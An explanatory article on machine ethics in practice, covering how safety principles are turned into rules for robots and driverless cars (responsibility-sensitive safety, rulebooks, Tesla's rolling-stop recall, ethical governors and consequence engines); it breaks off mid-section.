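# Machine ethics in deployment: how safety and ethical principles fare in working robots and autonomous vehicles

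## What does it mean for a machine to follow a principle?

Machine ethics is the study and engineering of machines whose behaviour conforms to ethical norms. It is easy to confuse with robot ethics, a larger field. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe robot ethics as concerned with how the people who develop, make and operate robots ought to behave, and machine ethics with how the robots themselves can behave well. The two concerns overlap in commerce, because a company that advertises a safe robot makes a promise about both its own work and the robot's behaviour.

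For most of the history of automation, engineers had simpler ways of keeping people safe. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, describes two: keeping the machine in a strictly controlled space, as with automated trains and factory arms, or giving it very little power to affect its surroundings, as with robotic floor cleaners. A driverless taxi has neither safeguard, because it is heavy and fast and shares the street with children and cyclists. A care robot strong enough to lift a patient is in much the same position. The safety of people near these machines therefore has to come from how the machines behave.

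### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The field takes much of its vocabulary from the philosopher James Moor, who in 2006 classified machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. "Agent" here means anything that acts, with or without a mind. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor defines an ethical impact agent as any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant facts in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the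 prime example is an ordinary adult human. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* contrasts a kitchen knife, which merely has an ethical impact, with the blunt plastic knife on an airline tray, which is an implicit ethical agent because someone designed it to do less harm.

A cash machine pays out as an honest clerk would because its programmers cared about correct payment and wrote the checks, but nothing inside it represents honesty. Moor calls this acting "according to" ethics rather than "from" it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree, and Winfield and colleagues note that it remains controversial. For example, a car's software might attach a far larger penalty to striking a pedestrian than to striking a rubbish bin. The penalties express a moral ranking, and the software uses them to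 choose between actions, yet it contains no account of why people matter more than bins. One could argue either that the car acts from ethics or that it only acts according to it.

Moor thought that engineers who aimed only at implicit agents would be settling for too little, because more autonomous machines will need more ethical capability. He did not consider the lack of consciousness a fatal objection, since a chess program has none and still plays good chess. He took the lack of common sense more seriously, calling it probably the strongest objection to the enterprise. Winfield and colleagues, by contrast, hold that every robot that could do harm should be an implicit ethical agent, but that explicit agents bring their own dangers, including the risk that someone turns an ethical machine into an unethical one. In 2019, they knew of no explicit agents in real-world use, only a handful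 of laboratory prototypes. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still classes autonomous vehicles as implicit agents and regards explicit ones as largely a research programme. Robots controlled by language models, which accept written principles as input, are harder to classify.

Most machines now working among people follow a principle only in the sense that people have arranged for them to do what it calls for. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that people have their own motives for behaving decently, whereas the motive for a machine's good behaviour comes from its designers, users and regulators, who all need some way to check that they got what they wanted. The check compares the stated principle, meaning a published commitment or legal duty about how the machine will behave, with the machine's safety behaviour,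 meaning what it observably does when someone could get hurt.

### What stated principles look like

The notion that robots should obey principles at all goes back to fiction, to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Real principles mostly address people. In September 2010 a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science met at a retreat that two British research councils had organised, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The rules they wrote became known as the EPSRC principles, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, give the full text. In abridged form:

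1. Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and the processes for designing them should assure their safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and their makers should not use an illusion of feeling to exploit vulnerable users.
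5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary shows how easily such rules conflict. A care robot may usefully record a frail person around the clock and send the data to a hospital, but Boden and colleagues point out that this benefit competes with the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let makers and owners build "self-defence" capabilities into a robot. They offered the rules as a living document to inform debate and did not claim that the rules had legal force.

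Other lists differ in who must do what. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) includes a rule that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009, under which nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole working system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. It also includes the 2017 Asilomar principles, under which AI systems should be safe throughout their operational lives, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Qualifiers like that one, or "as far as is practicable" in the EPSRC text, are sensible because no engineer can promise the impossible, but they also leave the maker to judge how much is feasible.

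Some principles now carry legal force. On 24 June 2026 a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must also run audited safety management over the system's full life cycle. "Unreasonable" is hardly more precise than anything in the EPSRC list, but the manufacturer now has to produce evidence, and someone else inspects it.

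### From sensing to acting

A principle can affect an autonomous machine only through the steps the machine carries out. Suppose a driverless car is approaching a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it.

The car's cameras, radar and laser scanners first measure the scene (sensing). Software groups the measurements into objects and labels each as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a drifting plastic bag (classifying). It then estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths, each with a probability (predicting). Next it generates candidate manoeuvres, scores them for collision risk, legality, progress and comfort, and selects the best (planning). Finally, controllers convert this manoeuvre into steering and braking (acting). The cycle repeats many times a second. At 50 kilometres an hour the car covers about 14 metres every second, so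 a one-second delay in recognising the pedestrian can use up most of the distance available for stopping.

Engineers spread the principle "protect people" across many settings in this sequence rather than placing it in a single component. These settings include how little evidence the software needs before it treats a shape as a person, how wide a range of movements it allows for, and how heavily it penalises a near miss compared with a late arrival. Errors in one step also affect later steps. If the software labels a person as a plastic bag, the planning step will respond as if to a plastic bag, even if the planning itself works well. Winfield and colleagues stress that robots have difficulty perceiving that a human is at risk even in controlled settings, and that the size of the risk depends on context, since a fall that does little harm to a fit adult may cripple a frail one.

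The standard vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. This task includes real-time operation and tactics in traffic but excludes strategy, such as the choice of destination (ANSI, 2018). The SAE standard has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and the term "automated driving system" applies only from level 3 upwards. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the vehicle requests it, but levels 4 and 5 do not require this. The levels describe who does the driving and set no requirement for its quality, so a level 4 vehicle is not by definition safer than a level 2 one.

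Most automated driving systems work only within an operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which their makers designed them. The manufacturer defines this domain, according to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), so a company that promises safety also decides the conditions under which the promise applies. Even flawless driving on dry streets gives the public little evidence of how safely a car drives in snow.

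Many driverless vehicles also depend on people elsewhere. In remote assistance, a person gives a vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the person takes over the steering, braking and acceleration. Both arrangements raise a problem that UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) discusses under the maxim "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, which means that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. Its example is a ship's captain who moves ashore to watch over several automated vessels at once. If the captain cannot keep track of them all, the operator has to change the design, because telling the captain to stay alert will not help.

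### The chain from principle to correction

People turn a published principle into machine behaviour in stages: they set requirements, then design, test, release, operate and correct the machine. A hypothetical household robot that carries hot drinks can illustrate every stage.

A robot's maker states a principle, such as that the robot will protect people before saving time. Engineers then look for hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a full cup of tea above a crawling infant. They estimate the risk of each hazard by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. They then write a safety requirement, a testable version of the principle that specifies thresholds and circumstances. For example, it might require the arm to move no faster than 25 centimetres a second when anyone is within one metre. Designers choose sensors and write software to meet the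 requirement, and testers try the robot with dummies of several sizes, in dim rooms and on thick carpet. At release, someone with the authority to refuse decides whether the evidence is good enough. The robot then operates in thousands of homes that no engineer has seen. The maker corrects problems that arise there, sometimes through a recall, which is the formal correction of a safety defect. For software, a recall may be an update sent to every robot. An update changes the design, so it ought to go back through testing.

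Regulators have begun to write this chain into law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed UN technical regulation for automated driving. Manufacturers would set up a safety management system and validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. They would also document a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. After release, they would have to monitor the vehicles and report on them.

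A principle can drop out at any point along the way, and there are at least five ways for it to happen:

- Nobody specifies it. The maker promises a robot that is gentle with everyone, but no requirement mentions people lying on the floor, and the robot rolls over a sleeper's hand.
- Engineers specify it, but another goal outranks it. The robot slows down near children until dinner is late, at which point the penalty for lateness exceeds the penalty for speed.
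- Nobody tests it. The robot has a rule to stop for pets, and the first moving cat it meets is a customer's.
- A later update breaks it. New software raises the robot's top speed, and its old braking distance is now too short for a toddler in the hallway.
- People override it. The owner tapes over a contact sensor because the robot keeps stopping.

These failures can look identical to an observer, since in each case a robot has hurt someone or nearly done so. To tell them apart, investigators need requirement documents, software settings, test logs, version histories and records of human intervention. Robots do not keep such records by default. Winfield and colleagues argue that designers must build in secure logging of inputs, outputs and decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that without it investigators have almost no chance of finding the cause of a driverless car accident.

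A design review is the natural place to notice a missing requirement or a badly ranked goal. But the UK-RAS Network paper reports, from the experience of at least one of its writers, that reviews rarely leave room or time for ethical reflection. This is thin evidence, but it suggests an ordinary way for a principle to be lost without anyone deciding to abandon it.

### Broken promises and failed attempts

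A company breaks its word if it sells a machine that it knows will not behave as promised, or avoids finding out before selling it. It fails if it meant what it said and made a serious effort, but fell short. Either can lead to the same injury. In the example of the cat, the engineers may never have imagined an animal darting out from under a sofa, or they may have planned a test for exactly that, which a manager cancelled to meet a launch date. The robot's behaviour doesn't show which happened, but dated records of what people knew and decided sometimes do. The Uber and Cruise crashes are instructive partly because investigators obtained such records.

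The distinction affects the remedy, but not who is responsible. Boden and colleagues hold that when a robot's actions break the law, responsibility always lies with one or more human beings, and their rule does not depend on sincerity. A company that tried and failed needs clearer requirements, broader tests and faster correction. If the company broke its word, it may already have had the test results, and more testing will change little unless someone outside the company can make it act on them.

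Many real cases probably fall between the two, where a company believes its promise but has never worked out how it would know if the promise were false. "Ought implies can" applies here as well. No maker can guarantee that a robot will never harm anyone, so a company that advertises this guarantee is making a careless promise even before it ships a robot.

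## How is a principle turned into rules a machine can execute?

The planning software in a driverless car compares distances, speeds and probabilities. A principle such as "protect people before saving time" can affect its output only once people have expressed it in those terms. They identify hazards, write testable requirements, decide which requirement gives way when two conflict, and encode the result. Every step calls for judgement, and a number in a settings file can matter as much as the published principle.

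### Finding out who could come to harm

Engineers have long assessed machines for physical hazards. BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) first published in 2016, extends the same method to ethical harms. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) quotes the standard's definition of an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. The standard applies the usual meanings of hazard and risk to this wider kind of harm. The 2016 edition describes 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of employment, and suggests how to reduce each one and how to check that the measure works. According to BSI (2023), the current edition, BS 8611:2023, covers a robot's whole life cycle and includes revisions that help users identify ethical risks.

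Winfield and colleagues tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear that recognises its owner, tells stories and lets parents watch and speak through it. They noticed that a child might confide in the bear without realising that a parent was listening. They also judged the danger of parents relying on the bear as a childminder so great that the designers should remove the function.

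They then assessed Purrble, a plush toy already on sale. Its racing "heartbeat" slows when a child cuddles it, and the idea is that children calm themselves by calming the toy. The team found no privacy risks, because Purrble has no network connection and collects no data. But they found that a child who came to depend on it could become more anxious when the battery died or a sibling took it. One remedy was a low-battery indicator.

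A list of known hazards may omit the worst hazard of a new robot. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique from safety engineering to look for missing hazards. Participants take each function of a robot and ask what would happen if it happened more, less, earlier or later than the user expects, or if the robot did the opposite. The team applied this to Ari, a humanoid robot that, for the trial, would offer to call a relative whenever it detected signs of loneliness. Using the guide word "more", they identified seven hazards. One, absent from BS 8611, was that users may begin to doubt their own feelings if the robot keeps treating them as lonely. Using "opposite", they noted that some cultures value periods of seclusion, when an invitation to socialise would be unwelcome. But the five participants were also the paper's authors, and they ran out of time to discuss every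 function and guide word. The trial shows that the questions can help experts identify hazards, but not which hazards a frail person or a night nurse would have raised.

### Writing a requirement that a test can settle

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a process for turning principles into system requirements. According to IEEE's *Value Based Design*, a project team identifies the human values that a system affects, ranks them and writes them into the specification. The team also documents its trade-offs, which would otherwise remain hidden in the preferences of individual engineers. The process became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, in 2022.

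A team that has named a value still has much work to do, as the teddy bear example shows. "The child should know when a parent is listening" expresses transparency, but two testers could disagree about whether a given bear achieves it. A testable version might require a lamp on the bear's chest to light up within one second of a parent connecting, and at least nine out of ten four-year-olds in a trial to say correctly whether someone is listening. With that threshold, the team would accept that one child in ten may confide in the bear by mistake, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough.

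*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade press article, reports BS 8611's general benchmark for such decisions, which is that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. The standard also states that checking a robot's ethics requires a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to obtain, and that results may differ between users.

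There is little public evidence that either standard has changed a product. The Purrble team believed theirs was the first ethical risk assessment of a commercial smart robot toy, but academics carried it out after the toy's launch, and the maker did not use it during design. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 is guidance, and its foreword rules out claims of compliance, so buyers have no label to look for. For IEEE 7000, the encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering* mentions that the City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use the method, and that Austrian Standards had begun certifying individuals that July. Neither is evidence that any machine behaved better. Cost may be part of the explanation. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a company could adopt all their suggested measures and still make an adequate return.

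### How far is a safe distance?

How principles become numbers is better documented for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No driver can be sure of avoiding every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape another car that swerves into it. The model therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

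The researchers turn five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers should not hit someone from behind or cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap:

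d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- d, the minimum safe gap between the cars, in metres
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars, in metres per second
- t, the response time of the rear car, in seconds
- a, the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time, in metres per second squared (m/s²)
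- b_min, the weakest braking that the rear car will apply once it responds, in m/s²
- b_max, the hardest braking expected of the front car, in m/s²

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. By then it is travelling at v_r + a·t, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

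Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If they assume 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 metres. Changing this one assumption cuts the distance by almost half, even though the principle is still "keep a safe distance".

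The shorter gap is safe only if the assumption is true. A rear car following at 22 metres might be able to brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are worn or the road is wet. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at about 44 km/h. But the longer gap reduces the road's capacity. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour at 40-metre gaps and about 2,700 at 22-metre gaps.

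Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rule works within its assumptions. They call a situation dangerous once the gap falls below d. The rear car may then accelerate by no more than a during its response time, after which it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A rear-end crash can only follow a dangerous situation, and this response always ends that situation without a collision, so a car that starts at a safe distance will not hit the car ahead. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. A very high b_max would cover more real cars but make the driving extremely timid. With no upper limit, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, which determine what drivers may assume about each other.

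Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the model's formula compares where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be safely behind the front car even though the two would have collided before stopping. They added a term for this case. They also calculated following distances for two cars at 25 m/s, which ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. No one would accept the larger distance on a dry summer day, so they propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own following distance. It is then uncertain whether the car has correctly recognised its conditions, such as being on ice.

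The engineers who wrote Intel's software library for RSS had to choose numbers for its parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* takes 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, although it notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². A wide difference between the two values would keep the car out of dense traffic. At 50 km/h with a two-second response time, allowing for an acceleration of about 4 m/s² doubles the gap from 40 to 80 metres, while German drivers customarily leave 25. The engineers considered dropping this allowance when no acceleration is planned. They kept it, partly because a car may speed up unintentionally on a slope, and partly because, if the formula became law, the gap would apply whether or not acceleration was planned.

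Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, made a similar change to the formula, replacing the maximum acceleration with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier. They tested automated controllers on 6,146 car-following episodes, including 223 near crashes, from recordings of everyday driving in Shanghai. With the changed formula, the cars drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and left smaller gaps than with the original. RSS also made at least 80% of the human drivers' near crashes less severe. This is encouraging for the less cautious version, but replaying a near crash cannot show how the other driver would have reacted to a different car.

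Mobileye has a commercial interest in the claim that safety need not slow traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the same three researchers, argues that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by 66%, whereas their model restrains a car only when it is about to enter a dangerous situation. That may be right on average, but the gap between cars still depends on the values in the formula, and a longer gap takes up more road. Comfort similarly affects how hard a car may brake, as Uber's braking limits would show. Researchers still use RSS, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on it.

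### Limits, weights and rankings

A car has many requirements besides its following distance, and sometimes it cannot meet them all. Engineers can treat a requirement as a hard constraint, so that the planner discards any manoeuvre that breaks it. RSS works this way. The car calculates the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each nearby vehicle and obeys the lowest of these limits. The limits never contradict each other because the researchers chose the definitions carefully. If they had also required a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, the rules could have required it to accelerate and brake at once.

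A self-driving car's planner that may never cross a solid line will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. If every available manoeuvre breaks some constraint, the planner has no permitted option. Hard constraints therefore need a fallback for when the car cannot satisfy them all.

Weighted costs avoid this problem by giving each violation a price. The planner adds up the prices and picks the cheapest manoeuvre, so it always has an answer. The trouble is that the prices are interchangeable. Suppose a driverless van comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road and has a rule to leave 1.5 metres when passing. It can wait for a break in the oncoming traffic, or squeeze past now with only 1 metre to spare. The engineers have made close passing by far the most expensive item on this invented list:

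| Cost | Wait 12 seconds | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|
| Passing half a metre too close | 0 | 100 |
| Delay, at 4 per second | 48 | 0 |
| Extra braking | 20 | 0 |
| Holding up the cars behind | 25 | 0 |
| Energy to regain speed | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **108** | **100** |

The van squeezes past because the conveniences together outweigh the penalty for the cyclist's half-metre, though none does so alone. Doubling that penalty to 200 makes the van wait in this case, but if the wait grows to 36 seconds, the penalty for waiting rises to 204 and the van squeezes past again. A long enough delay will outweigh any finite penalty the engineers choose.

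Ranking the rules prevents this. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule in a "rulebook" gives a possible outcome a score of zero or more, with higher scores for worse violations. The engineers then rank the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. With clearance ranked above delay, the van waits however long the delay, because waiting scores 0 on the clearance rule and the alternative scores half a metre.

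The scores let a car break a rule as little as possible when it has to break one. The score for a speed-limit rule can be the number of seconds spent above the limit, and the score for a rule against hitting people can be the kinetic energy transferred to the person hit. A car that cannot avoid a collision will therefore still slow down. A rulebook also lets a car cross a solid line to avoid a crash, because avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane.

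But a strict ranking can be too rigid. If the van could pass the cyclist with 1.49 metres of clearance, it would still wait behind, possibly as far as the next town, because the gap is one centimetre too small. Engineers can fix this by treating anything above 1.4 metres as compliant, but that tolerance trades clearance against delay, which a strict ranking is supposed to rule out. The problem is worse if the top rule is to minimise the estimated risk of a collision. This risk is never quite zero for a moving car, so staying parked may be the best way to obey the rule.

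Someone must also decide how to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues gave their planner a scene in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one of them driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and a collision is unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those a third party caused, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. Such a ranking may protect the company in court while exposing the people in both vehicles to a harder crash. Censi and colleagues argue that regulation should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate, and that engineers should not choose them.

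The method also still lets engineers use weights, by combining rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one of the paper's experiments, the weight given to turning changed where the car moved into another lane. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019, but the paper estimates that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. Many rules would then share a group, and the engineers would need a way to settle conflicts within it.

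Adding a rule later is also hard. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve all the existing preferences only if it goes at the very bottom of the ranking. A safety rule written after an accident belongs near the top, where it can alter the car's choices in situations unrelated to the accident. Waymo's conflict of rules at school buses shows how hard it is to foresee every combination. A sensible design probably uses a ranking for the few things that must never be sacrificed for convenience and weights for the rest, with both tested after every change.

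### Should software break the law as people do?

In February 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in the United States because it had designed their software to break a traffic law. The cars were running a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision. The law required a full stop at junctions with stop signs on every approach, but owners could enable a feature that let the car roll through at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h). The car did this only where speed limits were low, visibility was sufficient and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. After meetings with the federal safety regulator, it disabled the feature through a software update.

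Engineers had specified in some detail the conditions for ignoring the stop sign, and those conditions resemble the ones under which many human drivers ignore it. In terms of the five ways a principle can drop out, nobody had forgotten the stop sign or failed to test for it.

There is a reasonable case for imitating such drivers. People predict each other's movements from habit, and a car that stops where everyone else rolls through may surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn more generally that overly defensive driving confuses other people and blocks traffic, and they say that reasonable care depends on social norms that change over time. Censi and colleagues say a self-driving car has to meet requirements that include "appearing natural" and fitting in with the local driving culture. A legal standard that compares software with a careful human driver might also make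 some allowance for common practice.

The case against programming a car to break traffic law is stronger for stop signs. Tesla's conditions for rolling through relied on the car detecting everyone near the junction, but a full stop is most valuable when the driver or the software has missed someone, because it gives extra time to notice, for example, a child behind a hedge. A fault that makes the software miss the child may also lead it to classify rolling through as safe. A company that programs the habit also repeats a single driver's bad decision in every car with the feature switched on, and has decided in advance that its customers will break the law.

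Software should sometimes break a traffic rule. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid hitting someone breaks a lower-ranked rule to follow a higher one, and most people would want it to. The rolling stop, however, broke a safety law to save a few seconds and a little discomfort. If the public considers a full stop pointless at an empty junction, legislators can change the law, as Idaho did in 1982 when it allowed cyclists to treat stop signs as give-way signs. Engineers could then encode the new rule openly.

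## Can a robot be built to reason about ethics?

In the methods described so far, engineers settle the moral questions in advance, and the car then follows their limits, weights or rankings. Some researchers have instead tried to build what Moor calls explicit ethical agents, whose software contains ethical rules and applies them to each new situation. Of the four designs that have shaped this work, one blocks forbidden actions, another simulates what each action would lead to, a third picks the plan that breaks the least serious rule, and the fourth learns rules from experts' judgements. All four have worked in demonstrations where the machines had little to perceive and few people to deal with.

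### A governor that blocks forbidden actions

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed the "ethical governor" for armed military robots. They named it after the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe bounds. Their version sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, lists Arkin's reasons for thinking that such robots could behave better than soldiers, including that a robot does not need to protect itself and has no emotions to distort its judgement.

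The governor receives the proposed attack, information about the target and its surroundings, and a list of constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war, and others are obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. Each is a logical statement that the software can evaluate as true or false. The prohibition that protects cultural property, for example, becomes true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor then works in three steps:

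1. It checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them is true.
2. It checks the obligations and blocks the attack if none of them is true, because nothing then requires the robot to fire.
3. It compares weapons and firing positions, looking for the combination that does the least collateral damage. If even this is too much for the military importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon is acceptable.

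The system either permits an attack, possibly with a different weapon or position, or blocks it and reports to the operator which constraint was responsible. The robot therefore does not fire unless there is a positive reason to shoot.

The logic is simple, but every step relies on a difficult judgement. The robot's perception software must already have distinguished fighters from farmers. Sharkey reports the philosopher Andreas Matthias's objection that many of the rules are unclear. Rules of engagement for Kosovo allowed soldiers to use force against someone "about to commit an act which endangers life" if nothing else could prevent it, and a robot could apply this rule only if it understood people's intentions. Matthias also noted that the military can override the governor, and suggested calling it an ethical advisor instead. Nallur (2020) argues in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*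 that no known governor could work out whether the harm from an attack is proportionate to its purpose. Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulated missions, which could not settle any of these doubts.

In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said the design should also suit service robots, and that the team had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. According to Nallur, this version observes people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and intervenes if, for example, the patient starts yelling. It enforces rules about people's behavior, whereas the military governor restrains the robot.

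### A robot that simulates the consequences

A governor that can only veto a robot's actions cannot make it help anyone. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that ethical software must also be able to propose actions, because a robot that does nothing may allow someone to come to harm.

The "consequence engine" of Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, can lead a robot to intervene. In their example, a robot and a person are near a hole in the ground, and the person is walking towards it. For each action open to the robot, the engine simulates what would happen next and scores the danger to both of them, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

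| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is less dangerous for the person than a fall.

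The team tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine. Another stood in for the person and drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it could not sense. Because this second robot automatically steered away from obstacles, the first could rescue it by getting in its way. The engine ran twice a second on a laptop, using a simulator about 600 times faster than real time. Each half-second, it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to cover the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

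The robot avoided the hole every time when it was alone, and when one other robot was in danger, it rescued that robot every time. The team then sent two robots towards the hole at once, both starting at the same distance from it. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

In those 14 runs, the robot had time to save one of the other two. It set off towards one, but the engine soon ran again and selected the other, so the robot turned round. Winfield calls this dithering. The successful rescues depended largely on chance, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes led the engine to detect one danger first. The team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But almost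 any rule would probably have done better than none, even tossing a coin and sticking to the result. The robot failed because nothing made it stick to a choice, which is more a control problem than an ethical one.

The set-up also avoided most of the difficulties of a real rescue. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, the programmers supplied the location of the hole, and the "person" followed a simple program that the engine could simulate. A real pedestrian would be harder to predict, and might notice the hole or stop walking.

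The working robot also differed from the published rule, which puts the person's safety first. It added a score for approaching its own goal to a larger one for approaching anyone in danger. This is again a weighted sum, and the rescue came first only because the team had chosen suitable weights. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine with a strict order of priorities. Their version keeps the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, discards any of these that are worse for robots, and then picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal. They still could not prove that nobody would fall into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

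### Choosing the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed an agent called ETHAN for emergencies in which every available plan may break some rule. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the design assumes the machine's normal operation is ethical, because people have already tested or verified it. The agent reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, when the machine may need new plans that nobody has checked.

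A separate planner gives the agent a set of candidate plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it affects. The agent also has a policy for the current context that ranks violations by how serious they are. It chooses a plan whose violations are the least serious. Unlike a planner with only hard constraints, it can therefore always choose a plan.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) restates the formal definition. A principle has the form Eφ, where φ is a statement such as "nobody on the ground is hurt". It means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. Standing by while φ becomes false is therefore also a violation, as it was for the robot beside the hole.

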